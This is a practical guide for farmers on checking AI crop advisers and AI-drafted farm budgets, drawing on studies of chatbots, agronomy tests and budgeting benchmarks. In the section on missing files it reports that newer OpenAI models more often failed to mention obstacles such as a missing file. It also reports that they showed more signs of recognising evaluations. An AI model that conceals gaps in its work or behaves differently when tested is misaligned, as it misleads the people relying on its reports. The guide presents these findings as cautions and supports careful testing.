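The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), funded by the Gates Foundation, supported five teams that built AI advisers for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows one question through such a system. A bean grower in Kenya phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. Software transcribes the recording and translates it into English. Another program identifies the crop, determines that the answer depends on the weather and requests a forecast. The language model receives the question and the forecast, finds planting advice in a library of approved documents and writes a reply. Further software translates the reply into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after the question.

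Errors can arise before a question reaches the language model. In one Hindi example, the software mistook "mushroom" for a similar-sounding word, which was then translated into English as "mosquitoes", so the search fetched irrelevant material. Translation programs also turned some spellings of the Hindi word for rice into "money". An English farmer dictating a product name in a tractor cab could have similar trouble. Asking the tool to restate the crop, product and growth stage before it answers should expose such mistakes.

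#### The base model

The base model is a general language model such as GPT or Gemini. Its training text comes from many countries and years, so the model may give a dose that was correct in Nebraska in 2015, or one that matches no document.

Developers can reduce these errors by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of checked examples. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at Digital Green, a non-profit that runs a farm chatbot. Agricultural experts corrected answers to farmers' questions, producing 11,966 approved question-answer pairs. The researchers then split the answers into single facts, each with the details a farmer would need to act on it. One fact is that rice should get its first 60 kg/ha of urea 21 days after transplanting.

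Recall is the share of the expert-checked facts that appeared in the model's answers. Fine-tuning raised it from 26.2% to 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, but the answers still left out about half of those facts.

The researchers also report F1, a score that combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the model's statements that match the checked facts:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 rose from 37.2% to 51.8%. If the researchers calculated it from overall averages, precision must have fallen from about 64% to 53%. The fine-tuned model would then have given more of the right facts, but a larger share of its statements would have matched none of them. Some of those statements may still have been true. Even if a supplier trained its AI adviser on expert-checked facts, the adviser's answers may include facts that no expert has checked.

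#### Approved documents

Retrieval gives the model documents to work from. The supplier divides approved documents into short passages, and a search program finds the ones that best match each question and adds them to the text the model receives. The model then depends less on its training text, and the farmer can check the source. Updates are also easier, because the supplier can replace an old document without retraining the model. Singh and colleagues did not directly compare retrieval with fine-tuning, so their results don't show which is more accurate.

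The search may return outdated guidance, advice for another region or a passage about a product with a similar name. If the library contains nothing relevant, the model may answer from its training text without indicating this. It can also misstate a correct passage. Collis and colleagues therefore warn that AI advisers that use retrieval can still give unsafe advice. Their teams used from dozens to more than 100 sources, and checking them took a lot of skilled work.

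#### Farm records and weather

A language model linked to farm records and live data can give answers specific to one field. The model writes a structured request containing details such as a field name and a date, and another program fetches the data. If the request names the wrong field, the model receives accurate data about the wrong field. The resulting answer may be more convincing than a generic one because it contains the farm's own figures.

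#### Simulators and code

Some advisers pass calculations to ordinary code. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the result is still wrong if the model enters the wrong dose or area. Others use a crop simulator to test a plan before recommending it.

*Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) links the language model DeepSeek-R1 to APSIM, a process-based crop simulator. DeepSeek-R1 plans a maize season, including the sowing date, fertiliser and irrigation. APSIM simulates the crop and returns the yield and any shortages of water or nitrogen, and DeepSeek-R1 then revises the plan. With weather from 2015 to 2024 in Mandya, southern India, the average simulated yield was 8.1 t/ha under the standard local advice and 9.3 t/ha under the best version of the system.

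Some of that gain came from hindsight. In the drought year of 2019, the standard advice yielded 7.0 t/ha. One version of the system first produced a plan under which the crop suffered from the drought in the same way. After receiving the simulated result, it replayed the season, which a farmer can't do. This time it added a mulch to keep water in the soil, changed the fertiliser and reached 8.2 t/ha.

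Another version used written lessons from earlier seasons and reached 8.0 t/ha in 2019 on its first attempt, which is fairer evidence. But its plan included 5 t/ha of manure and deep cultivation, and the researchers compared yields without subtracting costs. A simulator can help rule out a plan that leaves the crop short of water, but it doesn't show that a plan would be profitable.

### What specialists made of the answers

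#### Weeds

In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four American weed scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot. ExtensionBot is a non-profit chatbot meant to draw only on material from American university extension (advisory) services. The scientists based their questions on ones farmers ask, and included some with several steps and a few with misspellings. They rated each answer excellent (3 points), good (2), fair (1) or poor (0).

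ChatGPT scored highest overall, with 60% of the available points, and the others scored 51% to 56%. A score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were correct. It corresponds to an average rating of 1.8, a little below "good". The highest and lowest scores differ by only about 0.3 points per question, and the chatbots often gave different answers when the scientists asked again. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any of the four is better than the others.

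On questions about herbicide labels, ExtensionBot scored 43% and the other three scored 19% to 33%, which puts them between "poor" and "fair". Most of the answers were incomplete rather than plainly wrong. When a scientist asked whether clethodim could control grass weeds in alfalfa, all four chatbots correctly answered yes, but they left out details that could keep a farmer from wasting the spray, such as the grasses it doesn't control or the risk that mixing it with another product makes it less effective.

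Other answers were misleading. According to DeepSeek's answer, metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweeds because the two herbicides work differently. But both block the same process in photosynthesis, so some weeds that survive atrazine also survive metribuzin. Gemini's reply to another question attributed one in ten herbicide failures to resistance without citing a source.

ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources, Gemini did so about half the time, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek rarely did. ExtensionBot's narrower set of sources helped it give a short, accurate answer on how to recognise herbicide resistance. But its answer on killing weeds with a flame was shallower than ChatGPT's because it drew on only a few documents.

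GROW doesn't give the test date or the model versions. DeepSeek's chatbot became widely known in January 2025, so the test probably took place after that. Without the versions, nobody can repeat the test on the same models or measure how much later ones have improved.

#### Cucumbers

Two Penn State University researchers, Leah Fronk and Jim Ladlee, asked several chatbots a standard set of questions about growing cucumbers in greenhouses. According to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), paid tools such as Grok 3 and the premium version of ChatGPT generally gave more accurate answers than most free ones. The free version of Gemini was also among the best, but the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot did less well.

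Fronk and Ladlee found significant limitations even in the best tools. They considered the tools useful for general crop guidance and for identifying pests and diseases from photographs, but not reliable enough for choosing pesticides and their rates, checking worker safety rules or detailed financial planning. The questions about cucumbers support this caution about detailed advice, but they don't test how well the tools identify a disease from a photograph.

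#### Why some agronomists gave higher ratings

The AIEP researchers got more favourable results. Agronomists in Kenya and India helped them build a set of 114 questions and answers, partly from 28,896 questions that farmers had put to the advisers. The researchers asked several language models these questions, and agronomists rated the replies for accuracy, completeness, relevance, practicality and clarity. Collis and colleagues report high ratings for all the models, with no statistically significant differences between them.

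These results don't necessarily conflict with GROW's. Scientists looking for every condition on a herbicide label will find more faults than agronomists rating general advice on planting beans. A tool can therefore score well on average across common questions and still give poor answers to the few where a mistake could destroy a crop.

The AIEP researchers also tested whether software could do the grading. Counting the words an answer shared with a reference answer was a poor substitute for the agronomists' ratings, because a correct answer can use different wording. A second language model, used as a judge, gave ratings that were similar to the agronomists' on average, though sometimes slightly lower. But its ratings of individual answers had only a low to medium correlation with theirs. Automatic grading may be good enough for comparing models broadly, but it is weak evidence that a particular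 dose is right.

Farmers' satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because a farmer who is happy with an answer may have had no way to tell whether it was correct. A survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP advisers found high satisfaction, but about a third of them said the information wasn't easy to understand. Half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the inputs.

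Many farm questions have no single correct answer. The right nitrogen rate, for example, depends on the previous crop and on how much fertiliser the field has already had. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write demanding questions whose answers didn't depend on such details. If a language model gives a precise rate without having these details, the rate is probably based on assumptions about them.

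### A season of advice in Nebraska

A language model that answers separate questions well may not manage a crop well for a whole season. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS) competition, teams make the decisions and university staff carry them out on small plots in the same field. In 2024, a research group used OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to help manage one entry.

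TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* describes that year's contest for sprinkler-irrigated maize. Each team had three randomly placed plots, totalling less than 0.2 hectares. Teams chose the maize variety, seeding rate, nitrogen, irrigation, insecticide, insurance, when to kill the cover crop and how to sell the grain. The organisers scaled the results up to a 3,000-acre farm (about 1,200 hectares).

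The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the AI-managed entry ranked in the top third for yield and did significantly better than the average farmer-managed plot, but its water-use efficiency was below average and it was not among the most profitable entries. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o information about soil, weather and past results, but it struggled when it lacked live weather forecasts, irrigation costs or data on differences within the field. Because the researchers sometimes adjusted its advice and it did not make the grain marketing decisions, the results do not reflect ChatGPT-4o's advice alone.

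Farms.com's *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) ranks the AI-managed entry seventh for yield. Farm 20 had the seventh-highest yield among the competing teams and below-average water-use efficiency, so it was probably the AI-managed entry. The table compares Farm 20 with two of the prizewinners, with figures converted to metric units.

| | Farm 20, probably the AI's | Contest average | Farm 16, most efficient | Farm 6, most profitable |
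|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, t/ha | 17.4 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| Nitrogen, kg/ha | 235 | 207 | 123 | 215 |
| Irrigation, mm | 284 | 201 | 197 | 228 |
| Grain price, $/t | 159 | 163 | 161 | 168 |
| Costs, $/ha | 2,738 | 2,664 | 2,553 | 2,671 |
| Profit, $/ha | 25 | 34 | 331 | 440 |

If Farm 20 was the AI's entry, the AI got a good yield but only an average profit. Farm 20 made $415 a hectare less than Farm 6. About $170 of that gap came from a lower grain price, $170 from a lower yield and $70 from higher costs. The university attributes the limited returns to simple grain marketing, but selling at Farm 6's price would have closed less than half of the gap.

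The comparison with Farm 16 is less favourable to the advice. Farm 20 used nearly twice as much nitrogen and 44% more water, yet harvested 0.5 t/ha less maize, and its costs were $185 a hectare higher. It was also one of ten teams that sprayed an insecticide, which TAPS later found had no economic benefit that year because there were few pests.

Much of the high yield may be due to the extra water. Irrigation accounted for 52% of the variation in yield between teams, compared with 21% for nitrogen. One entry in one season also can't show how the same researchers would have done without ChatGPT-4o.

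#### The disputed 2025 win

Nipuna Chamara, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln engineer behind the 2024 entry, entered again in 2025 with AI tools that could look up weather and market data. Farms.com reports that the tools recommended locking in maize prices early because new tariffs were unsettling the market, and that this helped profits. It also reports that Chamara's team won first place for yield in the sprinkler maize contest at Mead, in eastern Nebraska. The university's news page, IANR News' *TAPS*, also has a headline about a "winning contest entry".

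The official awards don't match these accounts. Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) lists a team of six other people as the winners of the yield award for irrigated maize at Mead, and does not list Chamara as a winner of any award.

Both accounts could be true if the AI-managed entry had the highest yield but wasn't eligible for the prize. Something similar happened in 2024, when a non-competing university entry narrowly outyielded the official winner. This explanation is a guess, though, and the 2025 win is weak evidence for AI advice unless yields for each entry confirm it. TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition* describes plans for about 30 teams with four plots each, so the full results would allow a proper comparison. Even a confirmed yield win would not show that the advice was profitable.

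### Newer models and guessing

Developers have since replaced all the models identified by version in these tests, including ChatGPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models would probably score higher on many of the same questions. But old labels, which one of the GROW testers considered a likely cause of the mistakes, remain on the internet. Newer models can also still give a confident answer when the correct response is that they can't answer.

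A supplier that has tested its adviser can report a guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the adviser either got wrong or declined to answer.

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60%, it answers 12 of the other 20 wrongly and declines to answer eight. With a rate of 5%, it would answer only one wrongly. A more cautious model that answered 60 questions correctly and had a rate of 10% would give four wrong answers and decline 36. It would be less helpful overall than the model with the 60% rate, but a farmer choosing a herbicide might reasonably prefer it.

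An error rate measured on general-knowledge questions may not apply to farm questions, and a model given good documents may guess less. A farmer can get some idea of whether a model guesses by asking it for the dose of an invented herbicide. If it gives one, its doses for real herbicides need particular care.

### A checking routine

The checks below take a few minutes. The label check is essential for any pesticide, however well the answer does on the others.

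1. **Ask for the source and open it.** The document should cover the right country, crop and product, and be current. The farmer should find the exact number in it, because an adviser can cite a genuine document that doesn't support its answer. If there is no source, the number shouldn't go into the budget or the sprayer.
2. **Compare the answer with the current product label.** The label on the container is the one to follow, since older or foreign versions may be online. The farmer should check the crop, dose, latest growth stage, number of applications and any restrictions on mixing products.
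3. **Repeat the question in a new conversation.** In the same conversation, the adviser's earlier answer becomes part of the text the model works from, which may make it more likely to repeat a mistake. Three different doses from three attempts suggest that the model is guessing.
4. **Change one detail that should alter the answer.** If the answer stays the same, the adviser may be giving standard advice that ignores the farm's circumstances.

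Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool made random errors one time in five, it would be wrong three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But if its document library contains an old label, it may give the same outdated dose every time. Repeating a question can therefore reveal guessing, but finding a consistent error requires an independent source.

The example wheat farm could use these changes for the fourth check:

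| Original question | Detail to change | What a sound answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| How much nitrogen does this wheat need? | The previous crop was beans instead of wheat | Recommend less, because beans usually leave more nitrogen in the soil |
| Can I use this herbicide on winter wheat? | The crop is winter barley | Approve it only if the label covers barley |
| Can I spray this wheat now? | The crop has passed the latest growth stage on the label | Advise against spraying |
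| Will this herbicide control my blackgrass? | The blackgrass is resistant to another herbicide that works in the same way | Warn that this one may fail too |

A farmer can also change an irrelevant detail in the question, such as the name of the field. If the recommended dose changes, the answer is probably unstable. A farmer who can't explain a failed check should ask a qualified agronomist before acting on the advice.

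Before relying on an adviser for a season, a farmer can test it on 20 questions with known answers, including some about labels. Even if it answers all 20 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test is worth repeating when the supplier changes the model or its documents.

The label check is still necessary when a model has a good score. A herbicide mistake on 20 hectares of the example farm could cost up to £34,000 in wheat income. Even if the chance of that mistake were one in 1,000, the farmer would lose an average of up to £34 each time they sprayed without checking, which is a lot to pay to avoid a few minutes' reading.

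## Checking a budget drafted or analysed by an AI assistant

A budget contains dozens of numbers, and an error in any of them can change the profit. Farmers can't look most of them up the way they can check a herbicide dose on the product label. But the numbers have to agree with each other and with the farm's invoices, so simple arithmetic will expose many mistakes.

The Packer's *Farmers Don’t Use AI for Answers* describes Jeremy Jack, an American farmer who uses an AI assistant to test input purchases, land agreements and equipment purchases before spending any money. Rachael Sharp, who farms in South Carolina, gives ChatGPT the product, field, acreage and tank size and has it calculate how much chemical to order. Both find it useful, but these are testimonials, and Sharp appeared in an OpenAI commercial, so they are weak evidence that the figures are right.

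### Errors and how they show

The example farm's budget should show a net of £200 a hectare, with £50 left after loan repayments. The table shows how seven errors would change that budget.

| Error | Example | Budget shows, per ha | Correct figure | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated cost | Nitrogen is still £1/kg in the budget after rising to £1.46 | £200 net | £99 net | Put a source and date beside every price |
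| Acres confused with hectares | Other variable costs of £154 an acre go in as £154 a hectare | £427 net | £200 net | Multiply by 200 ha and compare with the invoices |
| Double counting | Nitrogen has its own line and is also in "other variable costs" | £19 loss | £200 net | Look for the same invoice under two headings |
| Omitted overheads | The "profit" leaves out £900 of machinery, labour and rent | £1,100 net | £200 net | Compare the headings with last year's accounts |
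| Omitted loan repayments | The budget treats the whole net figure as spare cash | £200 left | £50 left | Compare with the bank statements |
| Broken formula | A new £45 insurance row sits below the rows that the total adds up | £200 net | £155 net | Change the new row and see whether the total moves |
| Missing file | The assistant could not open £60 of diesel invoices | £260 net | £200 net | Compare total costs with the accounts |

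Three of these errors leave the bottom line at the familiar £200, so a farmer who looks only at that figure would miss them. Double counting is easier to spot because it makes the farm look worse, though it could still lead someone to drop a profitable crop.

An assistant may also invent a cost. If nobody supplies a figure for contract combining, a language model can insert a typical one, and a figure such as £98.50 a hectare looks as though it came from a quote. Each number therefore needs a label showing whether it came from an invoice, a quote, last year's accounts or an assumption. The farmer can then replace the assumptions that matter most.

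Unit errors are a particular risk for British farms because many published budgets are American, with costs per acre and tons that are about 9% lighter than tonnes. Asking for the break-even yield helps to expose unit errors and omissions. If the example farm's budget left out overheads, its break-even yield would fall from 7.5 to 3 t/ha, which any wheat grower would recognise as implausibly low.

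Some formula errors are harder to see. Spreadsheet programs usually leave text out of a sum, so a cost the assistant stored as text can appear in the column without adding to the total. An assistant may also type a number over a formula, so the total stays the same when the price changes.

### Missing files

An assistant that can't open one of the farm's files may report the problem or carry on with an estimate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

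Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that the new models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. The tests didn't involve farm accounts, so a farmer can't use them to estimate how often a budget will have a gap. But they show that a newer model can be worse at reporting a gap, even if it does the rest of the job better.

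Before the assistant calculates anything, a farmer can ask it to list every file with its number of rows, the dates it covers and its total value. Suppose the example farm's accounts contain 412 payments totalling £300,000, but the assistant's list has 388 payments totalling £288,000. The missing £12,000 is the diesel, which appears in the table as £60 a hectare. The assistant should produce the list by running code on the files, because a language model can write a plausible row count without counting the rows.

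The same check works for records that a farmer dictates. Sharp tells ChatGPT about each seed sample sent to the laboratory, perhaps 15 in a month, and later asks for a spreadsheet of them. Counting the rows and comparing the total with the laboratory's receipts would reveal a missing entry.

### A subsidy application with a one-day deadline

The Sustainable Farming Incentive (SFI) pays farmers in England for environmental work on their land. Its second application window of 2026 opened and closed on 22 September. *Defra's handling of SFI26 is an absolute 'shambles'* (Farmers Weekly, 2026) criticised this. *Sustainable Farming Incentive 2026* (Case, 2026) reports that some eligible farmers missed out because they ran out of time.

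*How an AI agent helped a farmer beat the SFI deadline* (Case, 2026) reports that Clive Bailye, an arable farmer from Staffordshire, was in a London café with one step left on a valuable application, and that an AI agent helped him finish in time. This is good evidence that an agent can save time when hours matter. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, since an application submitted on time can still contain a wrong field area.

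The farmer is still the applicant, so some entries are worth checking by hand however short the deadline: the area of each field, the environmental work promised on it, any overlap with an existing agreement, the length of the commitment and the total payment. If the example farm entered a 20-acre strip as 20 hectares, it would claim for about two and a half times the land it had. It makes sense to do these checks before the window opens and leave only the submission for that day.

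An assistant working from last year's accounts may also carry a subsidy forward as if it were certain. On the example farm, £10,000 of expected subsidy would double the cash left after loan repayments, so it should stay out of the main budget until the farm has an agreement.

### Tests of financial analysis

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Data Analysis in Farm Management*, Bailey, Castiblanco Rubio and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o farm records as spreadsheets and PDF files. It identified trends in fuel costs and machinery servicing, and used benchmarks from American university extension services to interpret a farm's financial statements. The researchers call its performance generally strong, but it needed careful prompting, and its assumptions varied slightly with the wording of the request. The study was a demonstration, so it can show that these tasks are possible but provides little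 evidence of how often GPT-4o gets them wrong.

A small omission can also make a farm look financially stronger than it is when its figures are compared with a benchmark. The current ratio, a common measure, divides what a farm could turn into cash within a year by what it has to pay within a year. A farm with £150,000 of such assets and £100,000 to pay, including £30,000 of loan repayments, has a ratio of 1.5. If the assistant leaves out the repayments, the ratio rises to 2.1, and a scorecard that counts anything above 2 as strong would put the farm in its top group.

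### Tests of crop choice

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a task closer to what a budget is for, choosing a crop before knowing its price or yield. The models received a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021, along with that year's Californian prices and yields, and had to choose which fruit to grow. The correct answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in 2022. The test had 120 problems, one for each possible set of two or more of the seven fruits.

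When the researchers simply asked for an answer, early models did about as well as choosing at random, which would score about 30%. GPT-4 got 27.5% right, and o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, got 33.3%. Liu and colleagues found that the models' choices tended to follow the tone of the report rather than an analysis of what would happen if conditions changed. A farmer who pastes an optimistic market report into a budgeting request could get an optimistic budget for the same reason.

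The researchers' own method, also called DeLLMa, breaks the decision into steps:

1. The model lists the unknowns that matter, such as demand or weather, and a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value in words, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities.
3. The program uses those probabilities to draw many possible scenarios, and the model ranks the fruits across them.
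4. Ordinary code turns the rankings into scores, averages each fruit's score over the scenarios and picks the highest.

The best version got 73.3% right. Its steps also leave a record, so a person can see which assumption led to the choice.

Later results make DeLLMa look less dependable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *DecisionFlow* that GPT-4o got 50.8% right when asked directly, but only 27.5% and 44.2% with two versions of DeLLMa. Their own method, which makes the model tabulate and weight the relevant factors before choosing, raised GPT-4o's score to 76.7% but slightly lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 58.3% to 55.0%. A procedure that helps one model can hinder another, so a farm that changes assistants should test its budgeting instructions again.

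The scores are also less informative than the number of problems (120) suggests, because every answer depends on how the same seven fruits ranked in one year. The top fruit appears in 63 of the problems, so a model that always chose it when it was an option would get at least 52.5% right, more than GPT-4o did when asked directly. The original study didn't include the obvious baseline of choosing whichever fruit earned most in 2021. Its three baselines were all other ways of prompting a model.

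The test is also unlike a real budget. It leaves out costs, and nobody can switch from pears to avocados for a single season, because the trees take years to bear fruit. Newer models' training data may include the 2022 prices, so a high score today could partly reflect memorised prices.

More recently, Gui and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their simulated maize and soybean rotation, using a scale where a simple alternating rule scores 1. Before training for the task, the model scored 0.54 when it gave only its choice and 0.16 when it wrote out its reasoning first. After training, it scored 1.07 either way. Sensible-sounding reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the resulting choice is good.

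None of these studies had a model write a whole farm budget and then checked it line by line. The Nebraska competition measured the profit from a season's decisions rather than the accuracy of a budget. The studies' scores can't be used as an error rate for AI-written budgets, so a farmer has to test the assistant on the farm's own figures.

### What calculation tools add

*AgriWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much running code helps AI models answer questions about crops, fields and weather. A model that could only write text got 21.9% right. One that wrote a program and ran it once got 48.2%, and an agent that could read the results, correct its program and try again got 57.6%.

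Part of the first improvement probably came from access to data, because the text-only model could not look up field records. Repeated attempts more clearly helped, adding seven percentage points to the 50.6% that the same agent got with one attempt. But as the paper describes the process, a checking program compares each attempt with a reference answer and lets the agent continue if the attempt is wrong, and there is no reference answer for next year's budget.

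Even the best version got more than four in ten questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to "silent errors", such as a wrong unit, where the program runs normally and produces a believable result. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they removed the step that put maps and dates on a common basis. Budgets need a similar step because a farm's financial year may include the end of one wheat crop and the start of the next, so a year's invoices may not be the cost of one harvest.

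Some farmers would rather not upload their accounts to a supplier's computers. Liu, Yang and Hostens (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Agentic On-Farm Decision Support Systems*, tested 20 open models on one modest graphics processor to see whether a dairy farm could run its own assistant. The model turns a question into a database query, and the database does the counting. Only three models passed the first screening. Many ran out of memory, and the smallest often gave wrong answers or wrote faulty code.

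The three models that passed were then asked 30 questions, five in each of six categories, none of which was budgeting. Qwen-4B did best in most categories but was unreliable with records nested inside other records. A small local model may be good enough to look up last year's diesel bill, but these results don't support trusting it with the whole budget.

### Keeping the calculation visible

A language model can write a total without running a calculation. Current models often get such sums right, and many assistants run code in the background. But a total in a chat reply has no formula that the farmer can inspect, and asking again may produce a different figure. A spreadsheet or a short program gives the same answer every time from the same inputs, and the farmer can see how the answer was calculated.

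A workable layout keeps the inputs on one sheet, with a unit, source and date beside each number, and the formulas on another. For the example farm, the main formulas per hectare are:

net = yield × wheat price − nitrogen rate × nitrogen price − other variable costs − overheads and rent

cash left = net − loan repayments

break-even yield = total costs ÷ wheat price

The farmer can test these formulas in a minute by changing one input at a time:

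- With a yield of 7.5 t/ha, the net should be exactly zero.
- With a yield of 8.25 t/ha, the cash left after repayments should be zero.
- With wheat £10 a tonne dearer, the net should rise by £85 a hectare.
- With a cost £1 a hectare higher, the net should fall by £1. This is worth trying on every cost row.

If a result is different, the assistant has probably left something out of a formula or replaced a formula with a typed number. These tests can't detect a wrong input, such as last year's nitrogen price, because the formulas work equally well with it. The source and date columns are there to help catch those errors. It is safer to take the final figures from the spreadsheet than from the assistant's written summary, since the assistant may miscopy them.

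### A test with planted errors

Before using an assistant for a real budget, a farmer can test it on a budget with known answers, then plant errors in that budget to see whether the assistant finds them. The table shows this test for the example farm.

| Planted change | Result if the error gets through | What a sound reply does |
|---|---|---|
| None | No error to miss: £200 net, £50 after repayments, break-even yields of 7.5 and 8.25 t/ha | Gives these figures without reporting false errors |
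| Remove overheads and rent | £1,100 net, break-even yield of 3 t/ha | Asks for the missing costs, or calls the result a gross margin |
| Change 219 kg of nitrogen per hectare to 219 kg per acre | £122 loss, break-even yield of 9.1 t/ha | Questions the rate, which equals 541 kg/ha |
| Change the wheat price to £170, but attach a forward contract at £200 | £55 loss, break-even yield of 8.8 t/ha | Points out the conflict and asks which price to use |
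| Move the overheads to a file, name it in the request, but don't attach it | Any net figure at all, since the overheads are unknown | States that the file is missing before giving any results |

The nitrogen error can get through in two ways. The assistant may convert the rate correctly and budget for 541 kg/ha without comment, or it may ignore the unit and return the usual £200. The second reply looks right, so the farmer should record both the figure and whether the assistant mentioned the problem.

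A wheat price of £170 is believable, so neither an assistant nor an accountant could know that the changed price was wrong without comparing it with the attached contract.

As with crop advice, the farmer should put each version into a new conversation. The farmer should word the request as usual at first, because warning the assistant that the figures contain errors makes the test easier than real work. The farmer can then repeat the whole test with a standing instruction to list missing files, conflicting figures and assumptions, to see whether that instruction helps. OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests that it may.

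The files should also look like the farm's normal ones. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. An assistant might be more careful with a file called "error test" than with a copy of the real budget.

Running each version three times gives 15 runs, 12 of which contain a planted error. Even if the assistant caught all 12, its true miss rate for these errors could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers only four kinds of mistake, so a perfect result supports using the assistant for a first draft, but that draft still needs checking against the invoices.

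A poor result is more informative. An assistant that gets the unaltered budget wrong is unsuitable for budgeting. One that calculates correctly but overlooks missing costs could still build the spreadsheet if the farmer enters the numbers and compares the headings with last year's accounts.

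## Putting forecast uncertainty into the budget

A spreadsheet with correct formulas turns one yield forecast into one profit figure. On the example farm, a yield of 8.5 t/ha leaves £50 a hectare after loan repayments. The actual yield will almost certainly be different, so the farmer also needs to know how likely it is to be low enough to leave the farm short of money.

### From one yield to a range

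Suppose the forecast is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which larger errors are rarer. About two-thirds of harvests then fall within one standard deviation of the forecast.

The farm needs 8.25 t/ha to meet its loan repayments. If the standard deviation is 1.0 t/ha, that yield is 0.25 standard deviations below the forecast of 8.5 t/ha ((8.5 − 8.25) ÷ 1.0 = 0.25). A normal table, or a spreadsheet's normal distribution function, gives a 40% chance of harvesting less than the farm needs.

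| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of missing the loan repayments | Chance of not covering costs | Reserve needed to meet repayments nine years in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 t/ha | 40% | 16% | £41,000 |
| 0.5 t/ha | 31% | 2% | £16,000 |

The reserve in the last column is cash or an agreed overdraft. With a standard deviation of 1.0 t/ha, one harvest in ten would be below about 7.2 t/ha. At that yield and £200 a tonne, income would be £206 a hectare short of costs and repayments, or £41,000 over the farm.

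A forecast twice as accurate makes a loss much less likely and cuts the reserve by more than half. But it lowers the chance of missing the repayments by only nine percentage points, from 40% to 31%, because the budget leaves so little after repayments. The farmer could get the same reduction by spreading the loan over more years, so that repayments fall from £150 to £100 a hectare.

The range can also change a spending decision. Suppose the farmer is considering a machine that would cost £8,000 a year, or £40 a hectare. On the single forecast, the farm can afford it with £10 a hectare left over. With a standard deviation of 1.0, buying it raises the chance of missing a payment from 40% to 48%.

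Estimating the standard deviation from a short record is difficult. The tool's typical (root-mean-square) error over the example farm's last five harvests was 0.65 t/ha, but without the one bad year it would have been 0.19. The normal curve may also understate the chance of very low yields. Case (2026) reported in *Early wheat harvest delivers mixed returns* that some growers' yields that July were more than a third below normal. On the example farm, that would mean a yield below 5.7 t/ha. Under the normal curve, the chance of such a yield is 1 in 430 if the standard deviation is 1.0 t/ha and practically zero if it is 0.5.

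### Checking a tool's ranges against past harvests

Some tools supply a range with each forecast. It may be a confidence interval, which covers the average result, or a prediction interval, which covers a single new result. The two look alike, but a budget needs the prediction interval. Reuter and de Franca (2026) explain in *Are you sure?* that the prediction interval is always wider because it includes the ordinary variation between one result and the next. If a farm's yields over 19 years have a standard deviation of 1.0 t/ha, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 0.5 t/ha either side, while the 95% prediction interval for the next harvest extends about 2.2 t/ha.

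A forecasting tool is well calibrated if events occur about as often as its stated probabilities imply. To check this, a farmer can collect the ranges the tool gave before past harvests and count how many of those harvests fell inside. If the tool gave 90% ranges, about nine in ten harvests should have done so. The width of the ranges also matters, since a range of 0 to 15 t/ha would contain every harvest but be useless. The direction of the misses matters too, because a harvest above the range rarely causes financial trouble.

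Ten harvests are a weak test of a tool's 90% intervals. Well-calibrated intervals would miss three or more of the ten 7% of the time, and intervals that actually contained only 70% of harvests would still miss no more than one 15% of the time. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) describes a longer check, over 21 years kept out of the model. Even that is short for testing a 95% interval, which should miss about one harvest in 21. An interval that actually covered 90% would miss no more than one 36% of the time.

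Suppliers may offer results from hundreds of fields to make up for having few years of data. This helps less than it seems to, because fields in the same season share its weather. *Report shows wheat yields below average on 90% of farms* (Allison, 2026) describes the first AHDB report on the 2026 harvest. If yields had varied independently from farm to farm, roughly half of the farms would have been below average, rather than 90%.

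*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) measures this shared effect using 464 records of district wheat yields. Predicting each district's usual yield gave a typical error of 0.26 t/ha. Knowing exactly how much each season raised or lowered yields across all districts would have cut the error to 0.20 t/ha, so the shared effect accounted for about 42% of the squared error. Adding more districts from the same seasons would not show how much this effect varies from year to year.

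### Building an interval from past errors

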